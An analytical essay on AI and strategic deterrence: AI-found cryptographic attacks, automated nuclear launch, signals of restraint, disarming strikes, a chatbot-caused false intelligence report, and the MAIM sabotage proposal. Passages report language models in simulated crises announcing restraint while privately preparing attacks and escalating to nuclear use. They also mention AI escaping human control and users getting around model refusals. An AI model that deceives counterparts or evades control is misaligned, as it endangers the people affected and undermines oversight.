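HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital documents so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64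 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but users would have had to double the key size to get the same security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic published the attack on July 28. A cryptographer confirmed it independently within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme roughly 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company's newsletter. NIST now lists HAWK as withdrawn. However, Anthropic had told the designers about the attack privately in June, so they had much longer than 17 hours to consider it.

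The flaw would have been worthless as a weapon after that, but withdrawing a proposal is one of the easiest countermeasures. If banks and armies had already built HAWK into their equipment, replacing it might have taken years, and under the rule, a government that had the attack would have had a stronger case for revealing it.

The model could still find other flaws after Anthropic disclosed the HAWK attack. Anthropic also described attacks on weakened versions of several ciphers. Outsiders could check the HAWK attack without access to the model, which was still unreleased, as *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) noted. A government could similarly prove its AI's skill by publishing an attack on a system nobody uses, while saying nothing about its rival's systems.

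Such a demonstration persuades only if others can check it quickly. The model also found an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. A published result also does not reveal the full extent of its maker's capabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that the attack came from unreleased Claude models, so outsiders could examine the attack but not the models.

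### Credibility from automation

A rival that knows about a weapon may still doubt that it would be used, as nuclear powers often doubt each other's nuclear threats. A leader could try to overcome that doubt by giving the launch decision to a computer programmed to launch regardless of retaliation. The Soviet Union partly automated the decision with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

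*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026; first circulated in 2025) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, chosen at random, while members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

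| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | About 39 percent in both versions | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

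In the first sample, 20 percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat Putin controlled. The second survey omitted a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Its respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but they were not significantly more willing to give in.

The MPs' answers are harder to interpret because they became less willing to defy Russia but did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The drop in willingness (p ≈ 0.02) is also only borderline significant after allowing for the three outcomes the researchers tested.

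All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those given the automated version also read that the system was switched on. A real government would have to establish this for itself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz concede that this would be extremely hard, because no state is likely to share the source code and every state has a reason to bluff. They call the effects, which range from 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest." The surveys give some evidence that people respond to an automated threat they know to be real, but don't show that a government could convince a rival that it had built one.

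Automating retaliation makes a threat more credible because its owner gives up the ability to stop it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. An automated system might have launched a retaliatory strike, and hackers could also trigger or disable such a system.

An appraisal has to subtract this danger. Suppose automation lowers the yearly chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points, with $5 trillion at stake. That gain is worth $10 billion a year. If an accidental nuclear war would cost $20 trillion, an added accident risk of one in 2,000 a year cancels the whole gain. Nobody can show by testing that a launch system is safer than that, because there is no realistic record of nuclear wars to test it on. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that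 AI must never replace human judgment in nuclear launches (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*), but neither can easily check whether the other complies.

More credibility may not produce more caution. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. Results from language models are weak evidence about human leaders.

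### Assurance and signals of restraint

A threat prevents an attack only if the rival expects to be better off by holding back. A rival that expects an attack whatever it does has little to lose by striking first. Deterrence therefore also requires assurance, the rival's confidence that it will not be attacked if it holds back.

Powerful AI could undermine that confidence. Patell and Guest consider a future in which rivals fear that the United States will use AI to threaten their survival as states. Nobody knows whether AI could give any country that much power, but the fear alone might lead a rival to attack first or attempt sabotage. Demonstrating a capability can add to this danger, because a demonstration that deters a rival from invading its neighbor may also convince it that it has little time left to act.

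An aggressive government can easily make the same promises as a restrained one, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would not want to imitate. Sunk costs and installment costs both fail as signals. A government incurs sunk costs immediately and installment costs over time, whatever it does later. An aggressive government would willingly accept either, because it has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack.

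Tying hands means making a promise that would be damaging to break, for example by announcing it publicly. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. A dominant country might not care what foreign governments thought either.

Reducible costs, which a government pays at the start and recovers only by keeping its word, are more promising. For instance, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from breaking the promise. Losing $1 trillion of chips would not deter a government that valued dominance at $20 trillion, and the loss would matter even less if AI made the country far richer. The United States might also take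 the chips back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the adversary at the same time.

Even a sincere signal can go out of date, because governments change and leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, which would make aggression very difficult or impossible. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help with aggression, but users have often found ways around such refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can remove the refusals cheaply.

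Chips might provide stronger proof. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a security processor that would let an AI chip produce verifiable evidence of how its owner uses it. Rival states would have to trust the design, oversee the factories and keep a register of chips and data centers. Even then, someone who tampered with a single device might be able to extract a powerful model and run it elsewhere.

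Some measures are available sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, or giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs. Patell and Guest think any one of these would probably not be enough and suggest combining several. They also warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons could lead a rival to conclude that such weapons were close.

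A rival may not need complete reassurance, because it is probably unsure whether AI dominance is possible, whether the United States will achieve it and whether Washington would abuse it. Suppose the rival puts the chances of these at 50, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the one before. It then sees a 10 percent danger to its survival. If it would start a war only when that danger exceeded 8 percent, signals that lower the chance of abuse from 40 to 30 percent are enough, because the danger falls to 7.5 percent. If the rival were already certain of American dominance, the same signals would leave the danger at 30 percent.

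## Whether AI capability can deter as stably as nuclear weapons

A weapon can discourage deliberate attacks and still make war more likely, if it gives either side a reason to strike early. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually came fairly close to it, helped by physical features of nuclear weapons that AI systems only partly share.

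### Why nuclear deterrence was comparatively stable

Wohlstetter (1959), a strategist at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a force deters only if it has second-strike capability, meaning that it could still retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Many Western writers in the late 1950s believed instead that peace followed automatically once both sides had hydrogen bombs. One journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs would deter a country with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers sat in heavy shelters at ten separate bases, the chance of one surviving was about one in a million.

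Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliating force. It must run safely and affordably for years in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If the chance of clearing each hurdle were 90 percent, a weapon would clear all six about 53 percent of the time. If the chance of surviving the attack fell to 10 percent and the others stayed at 90, the total would drop to about 6 percent. Buying more bombers would not have been an economical answer, because a squadron cost about $500 million over five years and a $16 million missile might destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he gave the attacker a cost advantage of ten to one or better.

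Missile submarines later did much to solve the problem of survival, although Wohlstetter warned that they would have trouble receiving orders. Four other conditions also helped:

- Neither side could cancel the damage by getting ahead, because overwhelming a defense cost far less than building one.
- Satellites could count silos, bombers and submarines in port, so each side knew roughly what it faced.
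- New submarines and missiles took years to build, which gave a rival time to respond.
- A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, so everyone could tell whether a country had used its weapons.

These conditions never fully held. In 1959 Wohlstetter thought the technology was changing "with fantastic speed," and he doubted that retaliation would always be unbearable. He estimated that killing half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons, but about 60 if the city had strong shelters and more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

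Accidents are the main reason to doubt that nuclear deterrence was ever very stable. In November 1979 someone loaded a training scenario into the North American air defense command's computers, and the screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to order a launch. Norway had announced the flight, but the notice had not reached the operators.

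People caught false warnings of nuclear attack, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and historians disagree about how close any of them came to causing war. The absence of nuclear war between 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and 2026 can't settle how high the risk was. The chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 46 percent if the yearly risk were 1 percent, and about 93 percent if it were 0.1 percent. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent.

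### Autonomous weapons, cyber capability and a model lead

Each kind of AI capability meets different conditions.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Cyber capability | Lead in frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a first strike | Yes if dispersed, no if stored in a few depots | The code survives, but access to the rival's networks may not | Copies of the model survive, but the data centers that run it may not |
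| Does damage a rival cannot cancel | Guns and jammers can reduce it | Repairs can remove it | The rival can catch up |
| Visible to the rival | Hardware mostly, software hardly | Hardly at all | Computing partly, ability poorly |
| Changes slowly | Hardware in months or years, software in days | Often in days | In months |
| Clear line between use and non-use | Weak | Very weak | None |

**Autonomous weapons** come closest to meeting the conditions, but a force concentrated in a few depots would tempt an enemy to strike. Suppose two countries have 1,000 equally good drones each. If one country first destroys 300 of the other's drones in their depots, then by Lanchester's square law it wins with about 714 left. Both governments can calculate this, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike first. Spreading the drones over hundreds of sites would remove most of that advantage, but it would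 require more guards, vehicles and communication links.

Drones also make it harder to tell peace from war. States already use them to watch and harass each other, and they don't agree on how many intrusions amount to an attack. But the lack of a crew can also make retaliation less likely. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said might have killed 150 people, because he thought this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Governments may therefore provoke rivals more often with drones, while each incident is less likely to escalate, so the net effect on the risk of war is unclear.

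Cyber capability is easy to protect from bombs because its owner can keep copies of the code in many places. But it depends on access to the rival's networks, which the rival can close without attacking anyone. An owner that expects to lose access within days has a reason to use the capability early in a crisis. A rival that finds an intrusion also can't easily tell its purpose, since software placed in a command network to read messages may look the same as software meant to shut the network down. If the network controls nuclear weapons, a cautious government might assume the software was meant for shutdown.

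**A lead in frontier models** is the least like a nuclear arsenal. A government can copy a model to several sites in hours, but it needs large data centers and a lot of electricity to run many copies at once. An attacker knows where most of these data centers are. Also, no single act counts as using a lead, because the same model might design both drugs and missiles.

### How much a lead is worth

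The claim that a lead in AI could let its holder dominate rivals usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should try to reach AGI first because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else.

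Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move leaves both worse off. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better move whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a two-way race from 2 to 1 to reflect extra dangers, including AI that escapes human control, malicious use, preventive war and nuclear instability.

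That change alone doesn't remove the incentive to race, because 1 is still better than 0 and 4 is still better than 3. The incentive weakens only if racing alone is worth less than 3, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back would then do better by holding back too. The incentive to race therefore depends heavily on whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country with very advanced AI might dominate one with the AI of 2025, but they doubt it could dominate one that was only slightly behind. Keeping a long lead would also be hard, because competitors can learn from a leader's public models and send spies to steal the unreleased ones. Security specialists rank defenses against theft on five levels, the highest of which can stop the best-resourced states. AI companies were generally at level two or three when the paper appeared.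 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that the lead could still grow quickly if AI systems began to improve their successors without much slowing down, but they call this an open question.

### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

An AI lead would matter far more if it allowed one nuclear power to destroy another's weapons before they could be fired. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that such a strike has always been too expensive to be practical, but that AI could make it affordable by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to do most of the engineering and paperwork behind military hardware and to cut the hardware's cost to about a tenth. The country with the lead could then afford several huge projects at once.

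Submarines are the hardest targets. Under some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites carrying lasers might find even a stationary submarine within about 200 meters of the surface, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. Radar satellites could also look for the truck-mounted missiles that Russia and China disperse on land.

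The attacker would also want to interfere with command. Many nuclear powers plan to launch on warning, which means firing when their sensors detect incoming missiles, before any land. Pimpale thinks that an attacker is unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but that AI could find software flaws that delay it or make officers doubt what they see. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometers in about ten minutes, which leaves little time to resolve such doubts. Missile defenses would intercept any surviving missiles. Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to allow smaller warheads, which would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he thinks leaders would then be more willing to consider an attack.

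All these parts have to work within minutes. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. It would sink all ten only about 60 percent of the time. Even at 99 percent, at least one would survive in about one attempt in ten. If that submarine fired 80 warheads and defenses stopped 95 percent of them, about four would arrive, which is enough to deter by McGeorge Bundy's one-city standard. But the submarines' chances may not be independent, because a new kind of sensor could expose all of them at once. The attacker's confidence would then depend on whether it had tested the sensor properly.

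Pimpale's cost argument is weaker than his account of the technology. He starts with a $1 million nuclear missile and a $10 million interceptor, and shows that intercepting a missile would cost less than building one if the price of an interceptor fell to $100,000. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he predicts a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal, and a defense usually needs more than one interceptor for each missile.

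Pimpale's evidence for cheaper hardware comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of their spending. If AI made all of it free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require production costs to drop by 70 to 80 percent. Some of the production spending goes to engineers' pay, and parts can be cheaper to make than their prices suggest. He cites a navigation device that sells for over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. Still, forecasts for new weapons have a poor record. Wohlstetter described a missile whose estimated cost rose from $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957, and he found that such errors were almost always optimistic.

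A country that AI had made several times richer than its rival may not need a favorable price ratio, because it could afford to spend more. The rival could respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers, but might run out of money first.

### Deception and the time it takes to build

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, made the opposing case in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that AI can help those who hide as much as those who search. A country could use AI to design convincing decoys, imitate the radio traffic of real units and feed false data to the systems looking for them.

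Suppose a country disperses 100 missile launchers among 900 decoys, and an attacker's AI identifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. It will find 95 launchers, miss five, and mistake 45 decoys for launchers. An attacker that cannot tolerate five surviving launchers has to strike all 1,000 objects. If the defender can add decoys for less than the attacker spends on extra weapons, better search technology may not make a disarming strike more feasible.

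Deception has limits as a basis for stability. The defender cannot be sure that its decoys work, and an attacker that has seen through them will keep quiet. Wohlstetter criticized commentators who treated uncertainty as a deterrent in itself. He pointed out that an attacker can study the defender for years and strike when most confident. False data can also get into warning systems, where confusion is dangerous for both sides.

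A stronger reason to think that nuclear forces will survive for some time is that the systems threatening them would take years to build. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and watching every ocean would require many more. Pimpale's missile defense would need tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of general-purpose technologies that countries are unlikely to turn AI progress into military dominance quickly. A smarter model can reduce the time needed to design a satellite, but someone still has to build the factories, rockets and ground stations. Rivals would see much of this work and have years to add decoys or submarines.

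But a country may react long before the equipment works. Leaders who suspect that they will lose their ability to retaliate have a reason to enlarge their arsenal, rely more on launch on warning and take weaker warnings of an attack seriously. In 1979 officers had time to check the false attack on their screens against data from other sensors, but officers might not have time for that check in a country that had shortened its decision time to protect its missiles.

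### Preventive war

A state fights a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. As Wohlstetter wrote, "deterrence is a matter of comparative risks." A leader compares the risks of attacking with the risks of holding back, and holding back can look worse if the rival is about to gain a permanent advantage.

A hypothetical state values its independence and influence at 100. If it attacks now, it has a 50 percent chance of keeping them and loses 15 in the fighting, so the attack is worth 35. If it waits, it keeps all 100 unless the rival gains a decisive advantage, in which case it keeps nothing. Waiting is better if the chance of that is below 65 percent. Patell and Guest found that the leading country would struggle to make a promise of restraint believable.

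If the leading country can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the attacker's losses from a full attack might be 100 instead of 15. The attack would then be worth minus 50, which is worse than waiting even if domination is certain. So the leader's second-strike forces protect it against the most extreme reaction to its AI program.

A limited attack may be harder to deter, because the attacker may hope that it stays below the level that brings nuclear retaliation. Suppose a lagging state would lose 100 units of value if its rival gained a decisive advantage, and that striking a few data centers would halve the chance of this but lose the state 10 units. The strike is worthwhile if the state believes the chance would otherwise be above 20 percent. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, hope that this same incentive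 to attack will encourage restraint.

States that feared a rival's nuclear program have sometimes attacked it and sometimes held back. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared an Iraqi bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Nuclear weapons had a recognizable threshold, the first test. A government worried about a rival's AI would have to guess when the rival's lead was about to become permanent, and it could strike too early or over a lead that would have faded.

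### A false report in the war with Iran

The clearest known case of AI contributing to a dangerous encounter between the United States and China came from an ordinary office task. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

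*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result in the standard format, which made it look like any other intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

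CNN relied on four anonymous people familiar with the episode. One said it "almost started a war," but that is hard to judge. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, or with force if sailors had died. The incident had little to do with autonomous weapons, since people asked the question, passed on the answer and planned the operation, and other people caught the mistake. But it suggests that AI can cause more false alarms, because an analyst can now produce a convincing report faster than colleagues can check it. Schuler notes that different parts of the military used different systems and had no single standard for verifying what AI produced.

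### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese leaders would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship without knowing about the chatbot. Payne built this kind of misunderstanding into his simulated nuclear crises. The software occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, and the tournament lasted 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action did not have to match, so a model could announce restraint while preparing an attack. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete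 surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. They saw verbal descriptions of these actions, without numbers.

No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Eighteen of the 21 games ended in a knockout.

Deadlines had a large effect on who won. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no time limit, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75 percent of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended crises but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. This resembles the logic of preventive war, in which a player becomes more dangerous as its time runs out.

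The evidence is thin because each model played only 12 games against the others, and the scenarios differed in their stakes as well as their deadlines. The models may also be more aggressive than people. Payne cites an experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne's simulations are therefore mainly useful as a warning about taking advice from such models.

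### What the United States and China agreed

The two governments took some steps in 2026 to reduce these dangers. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, lists a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) gives a similar account. Such a channel could help after an error like the one involving the ship, if the side that made the mistake discovers it in time and the other side believes the explanation.

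Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers an interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave CNBC on his return. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

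Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent said humans should be involved in any military decision but ruled out autonomy only for major actions, so a swarm that chose its own targets in a small clash might be allowed. The agreement would also be difficult to check, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, and its owner can change the software in minutes. The understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear launches but has the same weakness. Humans were already involved at every stage of the ship incident, and their involvement helps only if they have the time and evidence to disagree with the machine.

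### When a deterrent has negative value

In the appraisal formula, these dangers belong in p1. An analyst can split the capability's effect on the chance of attack in two:

p1 = p0 − d + u

Here d is how much the capability reduces deliberate attacks, and u is how much it raises the chance of attacks through fear of a first strike, preventive war or error. Most official arguments for a deterrent concern d.

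In the earlier example, p0 is 1 percent, and having the capability available reduces the loss from $5 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Suppose the capability also deters deliberate attacks that would otherwise account for 0.3 percentage points of the annual risk.

| Added risk (u) | Chance of attack (p1) | Deterrence part | Use part | Total yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.8% | $10 billion | $4 billion | $14 billion |
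| 0.3 points | 1.0% | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 0.5 points | 1.2% | −$10 billion | $6 billion | −$4 billion |

The capability works equally well against deliberate attacks in all three cases. If u exceeds about 0.41 points, the capability has negative value even if it costs nothing. If it costs $10 billion a year, the program pays for itself only if u stays below about 0.19 points. Nobody can measure u that precisely, for the same reasons that nobody can measure d.

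The value a country gets from using its weapons grows as its deterrent weakens, because it fights more wars. An official who judged the program by its performance in combat would see its return rise as the country became less safe.

The formula also assumes that a provoked war would be as damaging as the one the capability was meant to prevent. That may be wrong for systems that can find submarines or disrupt nuclear command, because they could turn a conventional crisis into a nuclear one. An analyst should multiply the part of u that comes from this risk by a larger loss.

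Some spending can reduce u directly. If the country spent $2 billion a year dispersing its drones and protecting their communication links, and this lowered u from 0.5 to 0.1 points, the yearly gain would rise by $18 billion without any additional drones.

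## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development

Some strategists hope to use the threat of attacks on AI projects to encourage restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

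Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. They argue that a country that alone possessed it would threaten other countries' survival, and that those countries would notice an attempt to build it and could disrupt the project. Every government would expect this and hold back. The disruption would escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks to wider hostilities. The three writers offer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) both as a forecast of what governments will do anyway and as a policy that governments should try to make safer.

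### Acting before the feared event

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country instead acts before its rival finishes building the AI it fears. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

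In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, a nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger, the target can see who fired, and the target's own missiles will very probably survive and reach the attacker. They doubt that any of this holds when the trigger is progress inside a rival's computers and the response is sabotage.

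Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these standards apply to retaliation. A country that acts first does not need weapons that can survive an attack. It also does not need to reveal itself, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, no matter who causes the failure.

This answers the objection about surviving forces but only partly answers the one about attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to communicate "rising discomfort." A government that mistakes the sabotage for a hardware fault, or blames the wrong country, will not receive that message. The objection about reliability remains, because a preventive attack also has to work.

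In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. He argues that MAIM instead depends on both sides staying ready to launch one. Hendrycks and Khoja had told earlier critics that their case rests on the features of AI, not on the nuclear parallel. That is fair, but Mazarr's point about who gains by moving first doesn't need the parallel either.

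*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference between the two standoffs as a formula. A nuclear power will consider a first strike only if the prize is worth at least

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where I is the cost of acting, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they are fired, and D is the damage from retaliation. If acting costs $1 trillion, the chance is 50 percent and retaliation would do $10 trillion of damage, the prize must be worth $12 trillion. If the damage doubles, it must be worth $22 trillion. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, the threshold does not depend on D at all. A country that waits does nothing to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. A threat of sabotage would add a penalty that falls only on the country that goes ahead, though losing a project is much milder than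 losing cities.

### Whether a monopoly would threaten survival

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap between countries would be wide enough for this. In 2025, they estimated that China was about six months behind the United States, and they thought it could very likely steal a leading American model.

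The reply depends on what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A short lead could then grow into a large gap in ability. If research ran ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress at the old pace. The developers might also lose control of the AI they built, which would endanger their allies as well as their rivals.

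Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive more slowly, in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with many advantages taking years to reach factories and laboratories. Patell and Guest add that a rival might regard an American lead as temporary, and they criticize Hendrycks and Khoja for ignoring that the leader could cultivate trust. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider two motives for such a war: denying AGI's advantages to a rival and securing them for oneself. MAIM mainly addresses the first motive.

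The recursion argument shows that a small lead today can become a dangerous gap later. But it makes the next premise harder to defend, because faster recursion leaves rivals less time to notice it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes MAIM as working only if progress takes months to years. If progress is slower, no country gets a decisive advantage, and if it is faster, the others are caught unawares.

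### Whether rivals would notice in time

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI development needs a red line, a threshold that triggers sabotage if the rival crosses it. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest drawing the line at recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AIs on its own.

David Abecassis tested that proposal in *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay that the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his personal view. He lists seven conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line: no one can do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others can monitor it, and governments can communicate it clearly. He considers these three conditions MAIM's main weakness.

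A recursion might run too fast for anyone to respond. Even if it took months, the line would be very close to the danger, because the systems that write ordinary software could soon be used to disable a nuclear arsenal. Companies are also approaching the line gradually, with each new model speeding up research a little more, so no single step seems to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its main training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

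Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections say a recursion would take months to years, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. In Delaney's similar example, Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, yet the uncertainty still restrains it.

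These examples show that a red line need not be exact. But the victim can see a blackout or an intruding jet, whereas a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. The difficulty is therefore detecting whether anyone has crossed the line, rather than defining it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's remedy is inspection, which would let governments agree on earlier and finer red lines. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors but is weak without inspectors to detect violations. A government could instead threaten something easier to find, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

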